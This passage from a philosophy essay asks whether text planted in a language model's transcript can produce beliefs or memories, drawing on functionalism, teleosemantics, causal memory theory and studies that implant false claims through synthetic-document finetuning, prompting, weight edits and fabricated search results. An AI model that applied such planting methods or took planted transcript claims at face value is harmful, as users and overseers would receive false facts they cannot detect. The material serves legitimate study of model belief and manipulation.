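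Goldstein and Levinstein answer yes to the first part. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Those researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so interpretability researchers also edit activations and check whether the output changes as it should. The studies that Goldstein and Levinstein survey found that outputs do depend on such states.

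The Othello example bears on planted text, though Goldstein and Levinstein don't mention this. Researchers can feed the model a list of moves that it didn't choose, from a game that nobody is playing, and it still works out the position of the pieces. So a model's activations can carry structured information about a situation that it has only read about. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about action. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive, but they think the evidence doesn't settle whether the models' outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

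Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far planted claims behave like ordinary knowledge. They measured what they call belief depth. A deep belief, in their sense, affects reasoning about related subjects, survives scrutiny and challenge, and has internal representations like those of things the model already knew. They used 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

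They compared three ways of planting a claim. For prompting, another model wrote 20 sets of instructions meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used whichever worked best. For mechanistic editing, they changed selected weights that link a subject to a fact about it, whereas in version D the weights stay the same. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep the model from constantly bringing up the claim.

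Slocum and colleagues tested whether a claim affected related reasoning by giving the models tasks that didn't mention it. One false claim was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. They asked the models to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompted models and models trained on the documents tended to use the false temperature, while the models with edited weights mostly did not.

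The prompted models did much worse under scrutiny than the trained ones. Slocum and colleagues told models, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked them to rely on common sense. They also asked models to find the errors in a text supporting the planted claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. One false claim was that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022. After the warning, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it. The model trained on the documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. Training worked less well for claims that contradict basic science or history, which models could often recognise as false in a text.

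Longer reasoning made little difference to trained-in claims. In a test, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed sides while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

The probes gave mixed results. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classed the planted claim as true and the original fact as false, both after prompting and after training on documents. The researchers then ran a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims, added 20 unaltered subjects, and searched for any consistent difference between true and false statements. They trained each probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. These probes detected most of the planted falsehoods. They missed the most plausible ones planted by training on documents, including all of those about events after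 the model's original training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the claim, because the invented documents also had an unusual style.

Some of the prompting experiments used planted text in the strict sense. In one, Slocum and colleagues put 20 invented exchanges in the transcript. The assistant asserted the false claim in eight of these and gave true answers about other things in the rest. This worked better than pasting in a description of a world in which the claim was true, but less well than the best set of instructions, which in turn worked less well than training.

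Another experiment is closer to version B. The researchers began the model's reply with a web search the model had not requested, followed by an invented result that supported the false claim. This strongly shifted the answers of even an otherwise unaltered model. It had more effect than putting the same information in the instructions or a user's message. But the researchers asked only plain questions and didn't challenge the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the claim would have survived scrutiny.

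Prompting most likely did worse because it left the weights unchanged. Llama had learned the real result of the Kansas vote in training, and the prompt added a competing answer without removing the original. When the researchers encouraged doubt, Llama returned to the original answer. This looks more like going along with a claim for the sake of the conversation than believing it. Training on documents changed the weights, and it implanted all but the most absurd claims even when each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false.

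The file-total case differs because nothing in a model's training contradicts the claim that an unknown file's total is 412. If the user expressed doubt, the model would have no earlier answer to return to. Dropping the claim might also be reasonable, since a person who has read a figure once should become less sure of it after hearing that someone has been giving them false information. Everyday psychology expects people to revise beliefs when they get evidence against them. The scrutiny tests therefore show how entrenched a claim is, and a model can believe a claim that it would drop under scrutiny.

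Training on documents doesn't always change behaviour either. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Their answers to direct questions shifted, but their behaviour on related tasks did not. The experiment measured attitudes more than belief in a specific fact, so the two studies don't flatly conflict. But a functionalist can't assume that a state that produces the right answer to a direct question also plays the rest of a belief's functional role.

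If the state in B is too shallow to count as a belief, so is the state in A, because the model that really opened the file has the same context state and would drop the figure under the same pressure. On this theory, anyone who denies that planted text can produce beliefs must also deny that reading a genuine tool result produces them.

### The network or the character

A transcript reads like a script with parts for a user and an assistant. The assistant is a character whose lines the network computes. When the assistant states that the total is 412, the network might itself believe this, or it might only represent that the assistant believes it, as a novelist keeps track of what a character thinks.

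A functionalist would look for situations in which these possibilities lead to different behaviour, and Slocum and colleagues found one. When they told an unaltered model to pretend that a false claim was true, it answered simple questions much as a believer would. But when they described situations in which a wrong answer would do real harm, the pretending model was much more likely to abandon moderately plausible claims than a model trained on documents. So answers to simple questions can't by themselves distinguish pretence from belief.

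*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports a more direct test. One hypothesis is that the network predicts the character called Qwen3, including the character's mistakes. The other is that there is nothing over and above the character, so the network uses everything it has learned to do what Qwen3 cares about. To separate the two, the researchers wrote documents claiming that Qwen3 believes a false statement. If the network is only predicting the character, it should then assert the falsehood when it plays Qwen3 and tell the truth when it plays anyone else.

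The researchers trained the model on about 20,000 such documents for each claim. They then asked it 16 questions, half about what Qwen3 believes and half about the subject itself, and repeated each question four times under each of five conditions. Two sets of instructions told the model that it was Qwen3, one told it that it was Claude, one asked it to role-play Qwen3, and the fifth condition had no instructions. They also tried putting up to 30,000 tokens of the documents in the transcript instead of training the model on them.

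With the documents only in the transcript, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the false belief but did not itself act on it. After training, it asserted harmless falsehoods about subjects such as biochemistry moderately often when playing Qwen3 and less often otherwise. It was much less willing to assert falsehoods that could hurt someone, such as one about how a toxic gas forms. But one harmless claim, about haemoglobin, hardly took hold, and the model repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often when playing Claude as when playing Qwen3.

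A further experiment gave the network information that its character should lack. The researchers taught the model facts from 2025, along with the claim that Qwen3's training data ended in October 2024. A good predictor of Qwen3 should decline to answer questions about those facts. The model declined 5% of the time with short instructions that it was Qwen3, 6% with long ones and 17% when asked to role-play Qwen3. It declined 2% of the time when playing Claude and 0% with no instructions. Before it learned the facts, it had declined between 36% and 56% of the time. The character's answers mostly drew on what the network had learned, whether or not the character was supposed to know it.

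The researchers concluded that the model behaves a little like a predictor, but that it is mostly accurate to describe it as simply being Qwen3. They studied only one model, and they note that it may have taken "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act as people say Qwen3 acts, which would produce the same pattern. They also consider their test with documents in the transcript clumsy, since it is odd for a user to paste in a pile of articles about the model's false beliefs.

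For the file-total case, the result gives some reason not to assume that the network represents the assistant's beliefs as mere fiction. But the documents in the study openly described the character's belief as false, and nothing in B marks the claim about the file that way. The network and the character could most easily differ in version C, where the network might represent both that the tool returned 412 and that the assistant thinks the total is 421. One could test for this by asking the assistant for the total, then having the model continue the same transcript as a narrator describing what was in the file.

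## Teleosemantics: content from what a mechanism was selected to do

Current-role functionalists think a state's content depends on what the state does now. Supporters of teleosemantics think it depends on the functions of the mechanisms that make and use the state, and that those functions depend on the mechanisms' past. This is why Millikan denied that an accidental double of a person would have beliefs. On most versions of the theory, the unusual past of planted text doesn't lead to the same verdict, because the mechanism's past is what counts, and the mechanism in version B is an ordinary trained model.

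### How a signal gets its content

Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) starts with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. A monkey runs into a tree when it hears the leopard call, looks up when it hears the eagle call, and looks down when it hears the snake call. Papineau argues that these responses determine what the calls mean. Looking up helps a monkey survive when an eagle is near, so the call that makes monkeys look up means that an eagle is near. It would still mean this even if clouds and low-flying planes often set it off.

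In general, a producer makes a state R, and a consumer responds to R with some behaviour B. The consumer's function is to achieve some end E. R represents the condition C that ensures that B achieves E. The producer and consumer can be two animals, as with the monkeys, or two parts of one brain.

Papineau's account is much like Whyte's success semantics, except that the goal comes from a function rather than a desire. This makes it easier to apply to language models, which have no obvious desires but might have functions. The account also avoids circularity. On this account, a call means "eagle" because monkeys interpret it that way, and interpreting it just means acting in a way that suits the presence of an eagle. If interpreting it meant thinking about eagles, the content of that thought would need explaining in turn.

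"Function" here has a historical sense, meaning what a mechanism was selected to do. A heart's function is to pump, not to make the thumping noise that accompanies pumping. A function can be narrower than survival, so a heart that pumps has performed its function even if the lungs fail and the animal dies.

Frogs show how the theory handles error. When an insect flies past, the frog's optic tectum, a part of its brain, sends a signal, and the frog snaps its tongue in a particular direction. The visual system is the producer, the signal is R, the tongue-snapping system is the consumer and the snap is B. The snapping system's function is to catch insects. A snap can catch an insect only if there is one in that direction, so the signal means that there is. If a speck of dirt drifts past instead, the tectum may send the same signal and the frog may snap in the same way. The signal is then false,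 because there is no insect in that direction.

A signal can even be false most of the time. Papineau supposes that vervets give the eagle call on very little evidence, because looking up needlessly does little harm but missing an eagle can be fatal. The call still means "eagle", since looking up benefits the monkeys only when an eagle is there. A good outcome also doesn't make a signal true. A thirsty monkey might set off for a stream that has dried up and find a pool on the way. It gets its drink, but its belief about the stream was false and did not perform its function.

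### Four versions of the theory

Supporters disagree about what the frog's signal means. Millikan argues that its content depends on the consumer, the system that uses the signal to produce the snap. Snapping helps the frog only if it brings in food, so the signal is about food, or an insect that the frog can eat.

Karen Neander instead looks at what the state is supposed to respond to. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain her view, toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and selection favoured those states because they helped toads catch flies. Neander concludes that the states represent small, dark, moving objects. A toad that responds to a moving speck of dirt therefore makes no perceptual mistake, though it would make one if its detector fired with nothing there.

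Fred Dretske put more weight on learning within one lifetime. A state can indicate something just by occurring when that thing is present, as smoke indicates fire. Suppose a bird falls ill after eating a monarch butterfly and then avoids anything with the same wing pattern. The bird has an internal state that indicates the pattern, and through learning, that state has come to control the bird's behaviour because it indicates the pattern. This process, which Dretske calls recruitment, gives the state the function of indicating the pattern, which it can then fail to perform.

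Nicholas Shea's version, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is the broadest of the four. Shea asks which outcomes helped to stabilise a way of behaving, whether through natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to an individual's survival. Frogs' habit of snapping at little black flying things persisted because those things were usually flies, or nutritious, so success means catching a fly, or something nutritious. Shea agrees that Swampman's states would have no settled content when he first appeared, but thinks they could acquire it once he began to interact with his surroundings and learn from the results, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*.

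Dretske's and Shea's versions are the easiest to apply to a language model, which has learned a great deal but has no evolutionary ancestors.

### New states from an old mechanism

Selection acts on things that recur. Frogs have been sending much the same signal for a very long time, but the state of a model that has just read a particular conversation may never have occurred before. If it didn't occur during training, training cannot have favoured it.

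Millikan's 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* deals with this problem through derived functions. Her example is a chameleon that changes colour to match whatever it sits on. (Real chameleons change colour largely to signal to one another and control their temperature, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Suppose the chameleon settles on a surface unlike any that a chameleon has met before, and its skin takes on a new pattern. Selection favoured the mechanism that arranges the pigment, whose function is to make the skin match the surface. The new pattern derives its function of matching this particular surface from that mechanism, even though selection never favoured the pattern itself.

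Honeybees show how the same idea applies to content. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance that varies with the nectar's direction and distance, and other bees fly where the dance directs them. A dance can direct them to a spot that no earlier dance indicated, because selection favoured the rule connecting dances to places and did not have to favour each dance separately.

A model could have a similar rule for totals. Let Rₙ be the state that the model enters when it reads that a file's total is n. The rule would be

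Rₙ represents that the total is n

Training on many files could favour the mechanism that follows this rule. R₄₁₂ would then have content even if 412 had never appeared as a total in the training data. So a planted state can be new and still have content, provided that training gave the mechanism the right function.

### What does the selecting in a language model?

Next-word training comes first. Developers give the model a stretch of existing text and compare its predictions with the token that actually comes next. For each token, the model receives a penalty:

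loss = −log p(actual next token | earlier tokens)

The penalty, or loss, is larger when the model gave the actual token a lower probability. An algorithm calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

The next stage is preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, often for how helpful, honest and harmless they are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these judgements to train a second model, which then scores the first model's answers. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the preferred answers and lowers that of the rejected ones without a separate scoring model.

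Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, sometimes using tools over a long series of steps, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

Next-word training and preference tuning set different standards. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) illustrates this with an invented case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and nobody retrains the model. When the model completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", it is right as a prediction of the most likely next word but wrong as an answer to a question about Poland. Williams follows Shea in using training history to decide which standard applies. Next-word training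 doesn't penalise a common falsehood for being false, but preference tuning can, because the people who rate the answers care about what is true.

However, raters can reward only what they believe. If they hadn't heard about Kraków either, they would approve of "Warsaw". A critic could say that preference tuning selects for pleasing raters, and that truth matters only when raters know it. Shea's treatment of the frog suggests replying with the question of what explains the pattern of success. If raters usually approve of true answers because they have looked up the facts, the facts help to explain why the model's habits took hold. For file totals, this reply is stronger when a program checks the model's answer against the file.

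### Content about the world or only about text?

In 2021, Patrick Butlin applied a teleosemantic theory to language models and doubted that their outputs could be meaningful. Next-word prediction concerns relations between words, so it seems to give a model no function that involves the world. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) defends a similar doubt about models' internal states and notes that Butlin has since modified his view.

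Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that a model's proximate function is to predict tokens, but that by doing so it can also serve an ultimate function, such as describing the world accurately. They think preference tuning supplies such a function, because raters select for factual accuracy. Internal states that track facts then persist because they help the model give accurate answers, though the model can still get things wrong, just as a frog can.

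They also require a causal link between the states and the world, but this link can be indirect, through the training text, just as people can think about enriched uranium when they have only read about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that next-word training can be enough by itself in some areas. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe. A model could memorise descriptions, or it could keep track of the situation and work out how someone would describe it. The second method needs less capacity, so training should favour it. Their main example is Othello-GPT. Later research found that the model records each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. When researchers changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the model's activations, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. But Othello has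 fixed rules and few possible moves, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't assume that ordinary text works the same way.

Goldstein and Levinstein also treat representation as a means of prediction. A model would predict the words of a physics textbook better if it had some grasp of physics. So we can't conclude that a model's states concern only words just because training rewards only prediction.

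Grindrod's counterexample is a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model trained on texts in this language could still become very good at continuing them, so good prediction doesn't guarantee content about the world. The example doesn't show that a model trained on text about real things lacks such content, because those things help to explain the patterns in the text.

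Grindrod also thinks it would be odd if preference tuning determined whether a model's states have content, since tuning is a fairly minor part of training and untuned models already write impressively. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive performance and content are separate, since some very simple organisms have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive results without any. This seems right, because on this theory a state's content depends on its function, not on how capable the system is. Tuning is also less marginal than it was, as developers now rely on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and use tools.

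Like Koch and Green, Grindrod thinks that models' words have meaning, and uses another part of Millikan's work to explain why. People keep using declarative sentences partly because such sentences tend to give hearers true beliefs. A new use of a word belongs to this practice if the word's past usefulness helps explain the new use. Grindrod argues that this is true of a language model's words, because the model learned from a vast record of how people used them.

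Williams proposes a way to test what a model's internal states track. A model trained only to predict the next word might rely on the actual relation between countries and capitals, even when it imitates a writer who is bad at geography, or it might rely only on which names tend to appear together. The two patterns differ, because people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. A researcher could adjust the model's activations to fit one pattern more closely, then the other, and see which change improved its performance more.

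Chen and colleagues took a step towards such a test in 2023. They pushed a model's activations for a city away from the values that matched its real coordinates, and the model became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations closer to those values helped only slightly. Williams points out that they didn't compare this with a rival pattern based on word statistics. They also scored answers for truth, though the models had been trained only to predict text.

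### Does adjusting weights count as selection?

In natural selection, variation arises by chance, and some variants leave more descendants than others. In next-word training, there is usually one set of weights, and an algorithm calculates how to change them. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because in both cases optimisation creates a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* also allows for functions that come from training, since it describes functions as coming from natural selection or some similar process.

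A stricter critic could object that the training algorithm changes a weight because of what it calculates the change would do, before the change has done anything. A heart, by contrast, has its function because earlier hearts pumped blood. But training takes a very large number of steps, and later steps tend to undo changes that raise the loss. An arrangement of weights therefore survives to the end largely because of how it performed during training.

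Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection. The model's attempts vary partly by chance, because its tokens are sampled, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Shea's version of the theory doesn't need the comparison with evolution, since it already counts learning from feedback as a source of functions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière mention design as another possible source of functions for anyone who still finds training too unlike selection. Engineers choose how to build and train a model, as they choose how to build a thermostat. The drawback for teleosemantics is that a function that comes from engineers' intentions depends on minds that already have content. Training is therefore the better candidate for explaining why a model's states have content of their own.

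### Whose history counts?

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a machine version of Swampman: an untrained model whose random weights, by chance, exactly match those of a trained model. It would produce the same text, but they think its states would represent nothing, because no process had selected them to do anything. They add that even brief training would begin to give the states content.

In a variation, a model is trained only on next-word prediction but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that has also had preference tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it would have whatever content next-word training can support but would lack the content the other model got from tuning, even though no behavioural test could distinguish the two models.

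Both of these imaginary models have weights with an unusual history. The model in version B has ordinary weights and reads an unusual transcript. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't discuss this case, but their theory applies to it easily.

In the file-total case, the producer is the part of the computation that reads the tokens about the file and stores activations for them. R is the pattern of stored activations that carries the figure, and the consumer is the later computation that uses R to answer questions. Suppose training favoured this arrangement because it gave users correct totals. Answering "412" gives the user a correct total only if there is such a file and its total is 412, so that is what R represents.

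This reasoning applies no matter who wrote the transcript. A and B have the same producer and consumer, with the same training, and the model routinely handles inputs like the one in B. The state therefore has the same content in both. That content is true in A and false in B, where there is no file, just as the frog's signal is false when there is only dirt.

This content is general. The state may be unable to represent one particular file, for the same reason that Papineau's double may be unable to think about Rose.

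Teleosemantics has an advantage over Lewis's functionalism if planted transcripts become common. Lewis's account depends on which causes and effects are typical of a state, and these could change if most transcripts were planted. On the teleosemantic view, the state could keep its content even if nearly every transcript were planted, just as the eagle call keeps its meaning however many false alarms there are. This would change only if developers trained the model on so many planted transcripts that the mechanism acquired a different function.

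The theory also explains why a lucky result would not make the state in B true. Suppose the assistant pays a supplier $412 because of the planted sentence, and the supplier happens to be owed that amount for something else. The payment does some good, but the state, like the monkey's belief about the dry stream, has not done its job.

A theory like Neander's might give a different verdict. The mechanism responds directly to tokens, and the tokens in B are real. If its function were only to respond to them, the state would represent that the text gives the total as 412, which is true in B. Neander tries to avoid this sort of result by allowing that a mechanism's function can be to respond to a distant thing by responding to a nearer one, as eyes respond to objects by responding to light. So the state might still be about the file, but only if training favoured the mechanism for tracking files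 and not just text about them. This condition raises a version of Butlin's original doubt.

Some of the relevant history may lie within the transcript. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt containing worked examples can give a model a temporary function, since the model works out the task from the examples without any change to its weights. This wouldn't separate A from B either, because the model processes planted and genuine examples in the same way, and any learning from them is real in both cases.

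*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics assumes a system whose parts already use one another's states, and so can't explain how representation first arises. That seriously limits what the theory can explain, but it matters less for B, where training has organised the model before anyone types the transcript. We still need to show that a particular model contains the right kind of consumer. Landau and Keren think this will take detailed study of how the parts of a model work together, because similar patterns of activation can have different uses.

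Version C is easier for teleosemantics than for functionalism. The model has one set of stored activations for the tool result, which correctly represents the total as 412, and another for the altered sentence, which incorrectly represents it as 421. The model might use either set when it answers, but neither set's content depends on which one it uses this time.

### "I checked" or "this speaker checked"

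The planted sentence begins with "I checked the file" and then gives a total. Whether the model's state represents the model itself as having checked the file depends on what training selected the model to do with assistant turns.

If training selected only for predicting text, the model has no special use for the word "I". Internet text contains first-person sentences by millions of people, and a model predicts it better by tracking what each writer has done. The state would then represent that this speaker checked the file. But if training selected for using assistant turns as a record of the model's own acts, so that it could continue a task without repeating steps, the state could represent "I checked".

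The early part of a chatbot's tuning gives little support to the first-person reading. Developers commonly begin by training the model to imitate good replies that people or other models have written, so the assistant turns in those examples are planted text. Reinforcement learning over many steps is a better candidate, because the model then works from a transcript of what it has done itself.

But even there, "I checked" and "this speaker checked" are both true whenever the work goes well, so training may not distinguish them. The same problem arises with the frog, because the insects it catches are nearly always small, dark and moving. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* lists this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to such theories.

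Shea asks which fact explains the success. When a model uses an earlier turn to report the right total, it succeeds because someone or something checked the file correctly. It would have done just as well if another model had checked the file. This favours the content "this speaker checked", or even the simpler "the file has this total", which mentions no speaker.

The first-person reading has more support for plans and promises. If the assistant's turn contains "I will send the payment next", the task fails if the system reading it waits for somebody else to send the payment. Training that rewards a model for carrying out the plans in its transcript could therefore give it states about its own future acts. Its states about past acts might remain neutral about who performed them.

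Version B can't be used to choose between the readings "this speaker checked" and "I checked", because nobody checked the file and both are false. One can be true and the other false when one model takes over a conversation from another. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 opens the file and reports the total, and Claude Fable 5.2 answers the next question. "This speaker checked" would be true if the speaker is the assistant in the conversation, whichever model produces its words, but "I checked" would be false if "I" refers to the model now answering. If developers trained a model on many such handovers and rewarded it for treating them like any other conversation, they would be selecting for the neutral content, "this speaker checked".

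### Why the edited state is the hardest case

In A, B and C, the model's mechanism produced the stored state from tokens in the ordinary way. In D, a researcher set part of the state directly. The mechanism's history gives functions to what the mechanism produces, so it isn't obvious that the edited numbers get functions this way.

If someone paints a brown patch on a chameleon, the patch has no derived function of matching anything, because the pigment mechanism didn't make it. It therefore doesn't count even as a failed match. But if a scientist uses an electrode to trigger the usual insect signal in a frog's brain, and the frog snaps at empty air, it seems natural to say that the signal falsely represents an insect, because the snapping system evolved to use signals of this type.

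Whether D is more like the paint or the electrode depends on how the researcher edits the activations. The researcher might record a run in which the model read a total of 421, then copy the relevant activations into D. D would then contain a pattern that the consumer already uses for a total of 421. On a theory that emphasises consumers, like Millikan's, the state could then count as falsely representing the total as 421. Copying might also give the pattern a suitable history, since Millikan allows copies to inherit functions from their originals.

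Alternatively, the researcher might have a computer search for any numbers that make the model answer "421". The search could find a pattern that the model never produces by itself. Training would not have prepared the consumer to use such a pattern, so its effect on the answer would be an accident of how the model works. On most teleosemantic views the pattern would have no content, even if a functionalist would call it a belief based on the model's behaviour.

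A transplanted pattern sometimes works in a real model the way the model's own patterns do. Williams describes work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who extracted the numbers that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same numbers while the model was processing "China" could make it output "Beijing". But the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so a researcher can't assume that a pattern will keep its usual role wherever it is inserted.

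The researcher's intention could also give the edited state a function, the way people give a road sign its meaning. The content would then come from the researcher. The state in B doesn't depend for its content on the intentions of the person who typed the transcript, because the model's trained mechanism produced that state.

The puzzle about D may last only until the model answers. When it answers "421", that token joins the transcript, and the model processes it in the ordinary way. The model then has a normally produced state that represents the total as 421, alongside whatever the researcher inserted. The transcript now contains both figures, as in version C, and the new state is false for the same reason.

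## Whether a planted past turn can count as memory or knowledge

Current-role functionalism and most versions of teleosemantics assign the same content to the states in versions A and B, and functionalists add that if one is a belief, so is the other. But a true belief about one's own past isn't always a memory. Christoph Hoerl's encyclopedia entry *Causal Theories of Memory* describes a woman who has forgotten her first kiss and reads about it in her old diary. She can then describe the kiss correctly, but she still doesn't remember it.

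Davidson relied on a similar thought when he denied that Swampman could remember his house. The thought needs refining, because the diary does connect the woman to the kiss. The kiss caused her to write the entry, and the entry causes what she now believes.

### The causal theory

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher tried to say which causal connections count in their 1966 paper "Remembering". Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote their three conditions. For a public event such as a car accident, they come to this:

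1. The person now represents the event, within certain limits of accuracy.
2. The person observed the event.
3. The person's experience of the event helped to produce a state, or a series of states, that helped to produce the present representation.

The third condition excludes lucky guesses. Michaelian and Robins imagine a case in *Beyond the Causal Theory?* (2018) in which Roger attends a magic show, then loses all his memories in an accident and starts making up stories about his past. One story happens to match the show in every detail. Roger meets the first two conditions, but he is only imagining the show.

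Martin and Deutscher saw that the third condition was still too loose. In one of their cases, Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, and Gray tells him what happened in it. Kent's original experience is one of the causes of what he can now say, but he has relearned the story and doesn't remember the first accident. They therefore required that the experience leave a state in the person that helps produce the later recollection, though a prompt may help too. If the diary had brought the kiss back to the woman, she would have remembered it, because the entry would have revived a state that the kiss had left in her.

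The surviving state, or memory trace, must also carry the right information. Suppose a hypnotist at the magic show leaves Roger so suggestible that he later accepts whatever a friend tells him about the show. The show left Roger in a state that helps produce his account, but that state is suggestibility, not a record of the show. Martin and Deutscher required the trace to be a "structural analogue" of the event, with at least as many features as there are details the person can relate. Many later causal theorists require only that the trace represent the event.

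None of these conditions requires people to know that they are remembering. Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who agrees to paint an imaginary scene and produces a detailed farmyard. His parents recognise it as a farm he saw once as a child. The painter believes he made it up, but Martin and Deutscher conclude that he is remembering.

Hoerl (2014) disagrees in *Remembering Events*. He thinks the painter still knows what the farm looked like but doesn't remember the event of seeing it, which is why the painter takes the picture for an invention. Dorothea Debus also denies that the painter remembers, because she thinks a person with a real memory should be disposed to take it into account when judging what happened. A model could be in the painter's position if it wrote a story about an accountant and gave the accounts a total of 412 only because of an earlier tool result.

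### Applying the conditions to the file

Martin and Deutscher did not write about language models, so the verdicts in this table come from applying their conditions.

| Condition | Version A | Version B | Version C, if the model answers 421 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate representation | Met | Not met, since there was no file and no check | Right that the assistant checked a file, wrong about the total |
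| Observation | Met, if receiving a tool result counts as observing | Not met | Met, on the same assumption |
| Causal connection through a trace | Met, if a stored record can serve as a trace | Not met | Met for the check, but the figure came from whoever changed it |

Version B fails every condition for remembering a check. But the model did read the typed text. If that counts as an experience, the model might later remember reading that the total was 412, just as people can remember hearing a rumour about something that never happened.

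If the model in version C ignores the altered sentence and answers 412 from the tool result, it meets the conditions as well as it does in A. If it answers 421, the case resembles one that Sutton and Windhorst use against the causal theory. A witness sees a crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. After someone tells her it was green, she remembers it as green. Her first recollection has the causal history the theory requires but gets the colour wrong. She later remembers the colour correctly because of what she was told.

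The equivalent for the file is version C in reverse. Suppose the model miscopied 412 as 421, someone corrected the sentence, and the tool result then dropped out of the transcript. The model would give the right total because of the tampering. Sutton and Windhorst suggest that the causal theory might have to give up either accuracy or the unbroken causal chain in order to count cases like the green car as remembering.

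They also point out that human recollection normally combines material from many sources. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, calls a trace "monogamous" if a single event produced it and it allows recall of only that event. Many memory scientists think human traces are "promiscuous", meaning several experiences shape each trace and it can help someone recall several events. If so, the origin of a trace can't determine which event a person is remembering.

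This problem is much milder for a context state, because each token has its own entry in the cache. An engineer can point to the entries for the tool's "412". The old picture of memory as a storehouse of separate records fits a key-value cache fairly well, though many scientists reject it for brains.

### Does the model in version A only reread a diary?

Some services keep no cache between requests and rebuild the context state for each new message, so no activation survives between the model's receiving the file's contents and its answering a later question. The model then resembles the woman with her diary, or Kent listening to Gray. If the service keeps the cache, the original entries survive and help produce the answer in the way a memory trace should.

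The two services produce the same state, apart from rounding, and the same answers. It would be odd if the model remembered the file on one service and not on the other. A causal theorist who wants to avoid this result has to accept that a memory trace can pass through stored text.

Martin and Deutscher considered a rule that the causal chain in remembering must stay inside the person's body, and rejected it with two examples. In the first, a student who can't remember some chemistry formulas burns them into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the exam. The chain never leaves his body, but he doesn't remember what he read in the book. In the second, imaginary creatures receive a factory-made metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. While connected, they simply remember, much as people do, without asking the box questions. Martin and Deutscher count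 this as remembering, although part of the chain lies outside the body.

A transcript resembles the box because the model doesn't decide to consult it. Without the transcript, the model has no access to the conversation. The transcript also resembles the marks on the palm, because the model can report nothing about the file beyond what the tokens contain. People who remember an event can often recall further details by searching their memory.

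A stored tool result resembles the formulas on the student's palm less than it seems to. The student left out nearly everything about the experience of reading the book when he burned the formulas into his skin, whereas a service stores everything the model received from the file, so there are no further details to come back. The tool result also enters the record without the model writing anything down. Hoerl notes that a diary entry exists only because its author did something more than have the experience.

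So the answer may depend on which part of the transcript the model uses. The tool result is like the contents of the box, while the sentence "I checked the file; the total is 412" is closer to a diary entry, since the model wrote it after receiving the figure. If a developer deleted the tool result and kept only the sentence, the model in A would have a much weaker claim to remember what was in the file.

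Even if the model in A doesn't remember checking the file, it could still remember *that* the total is 412. Philosophers distinguish remembering an event from remembering a fact. Sutton and Windhorst give the example of someone who says truly, "I remember that I was stung by a bee when 18 months old", but knows this only from family stories. Remembering a fact requires little more than having learned it and kept it. The model in B can't remember the total, because there was no total to learn.

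### Remembering what someone else did

In *Persons and Their Pasts*, Sydney Shoemaker (1970) drops the second condition on ordinary memory, that the person who remembers an event must be the person who was aware of it at the time. He defines quasi-memory as a present state that corresponds to a past awareness of the event and comes from it in the right way, even if the awareness was someone else's. Ordinary memory is then a special case of quasi-memory. Shoemaker excludes knowledge that a person infers from evidence such as diaries and photographs.

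The concept of quasi-memory fits cases where one model takes over a conversation from another, as when Claude Fable 5.2 continues from Claude Opus 5.5. The second model reads the tool result itself, but the first model made the tool request. If stored text can serve as a memory trace, the second model could quasi-remember making that request.

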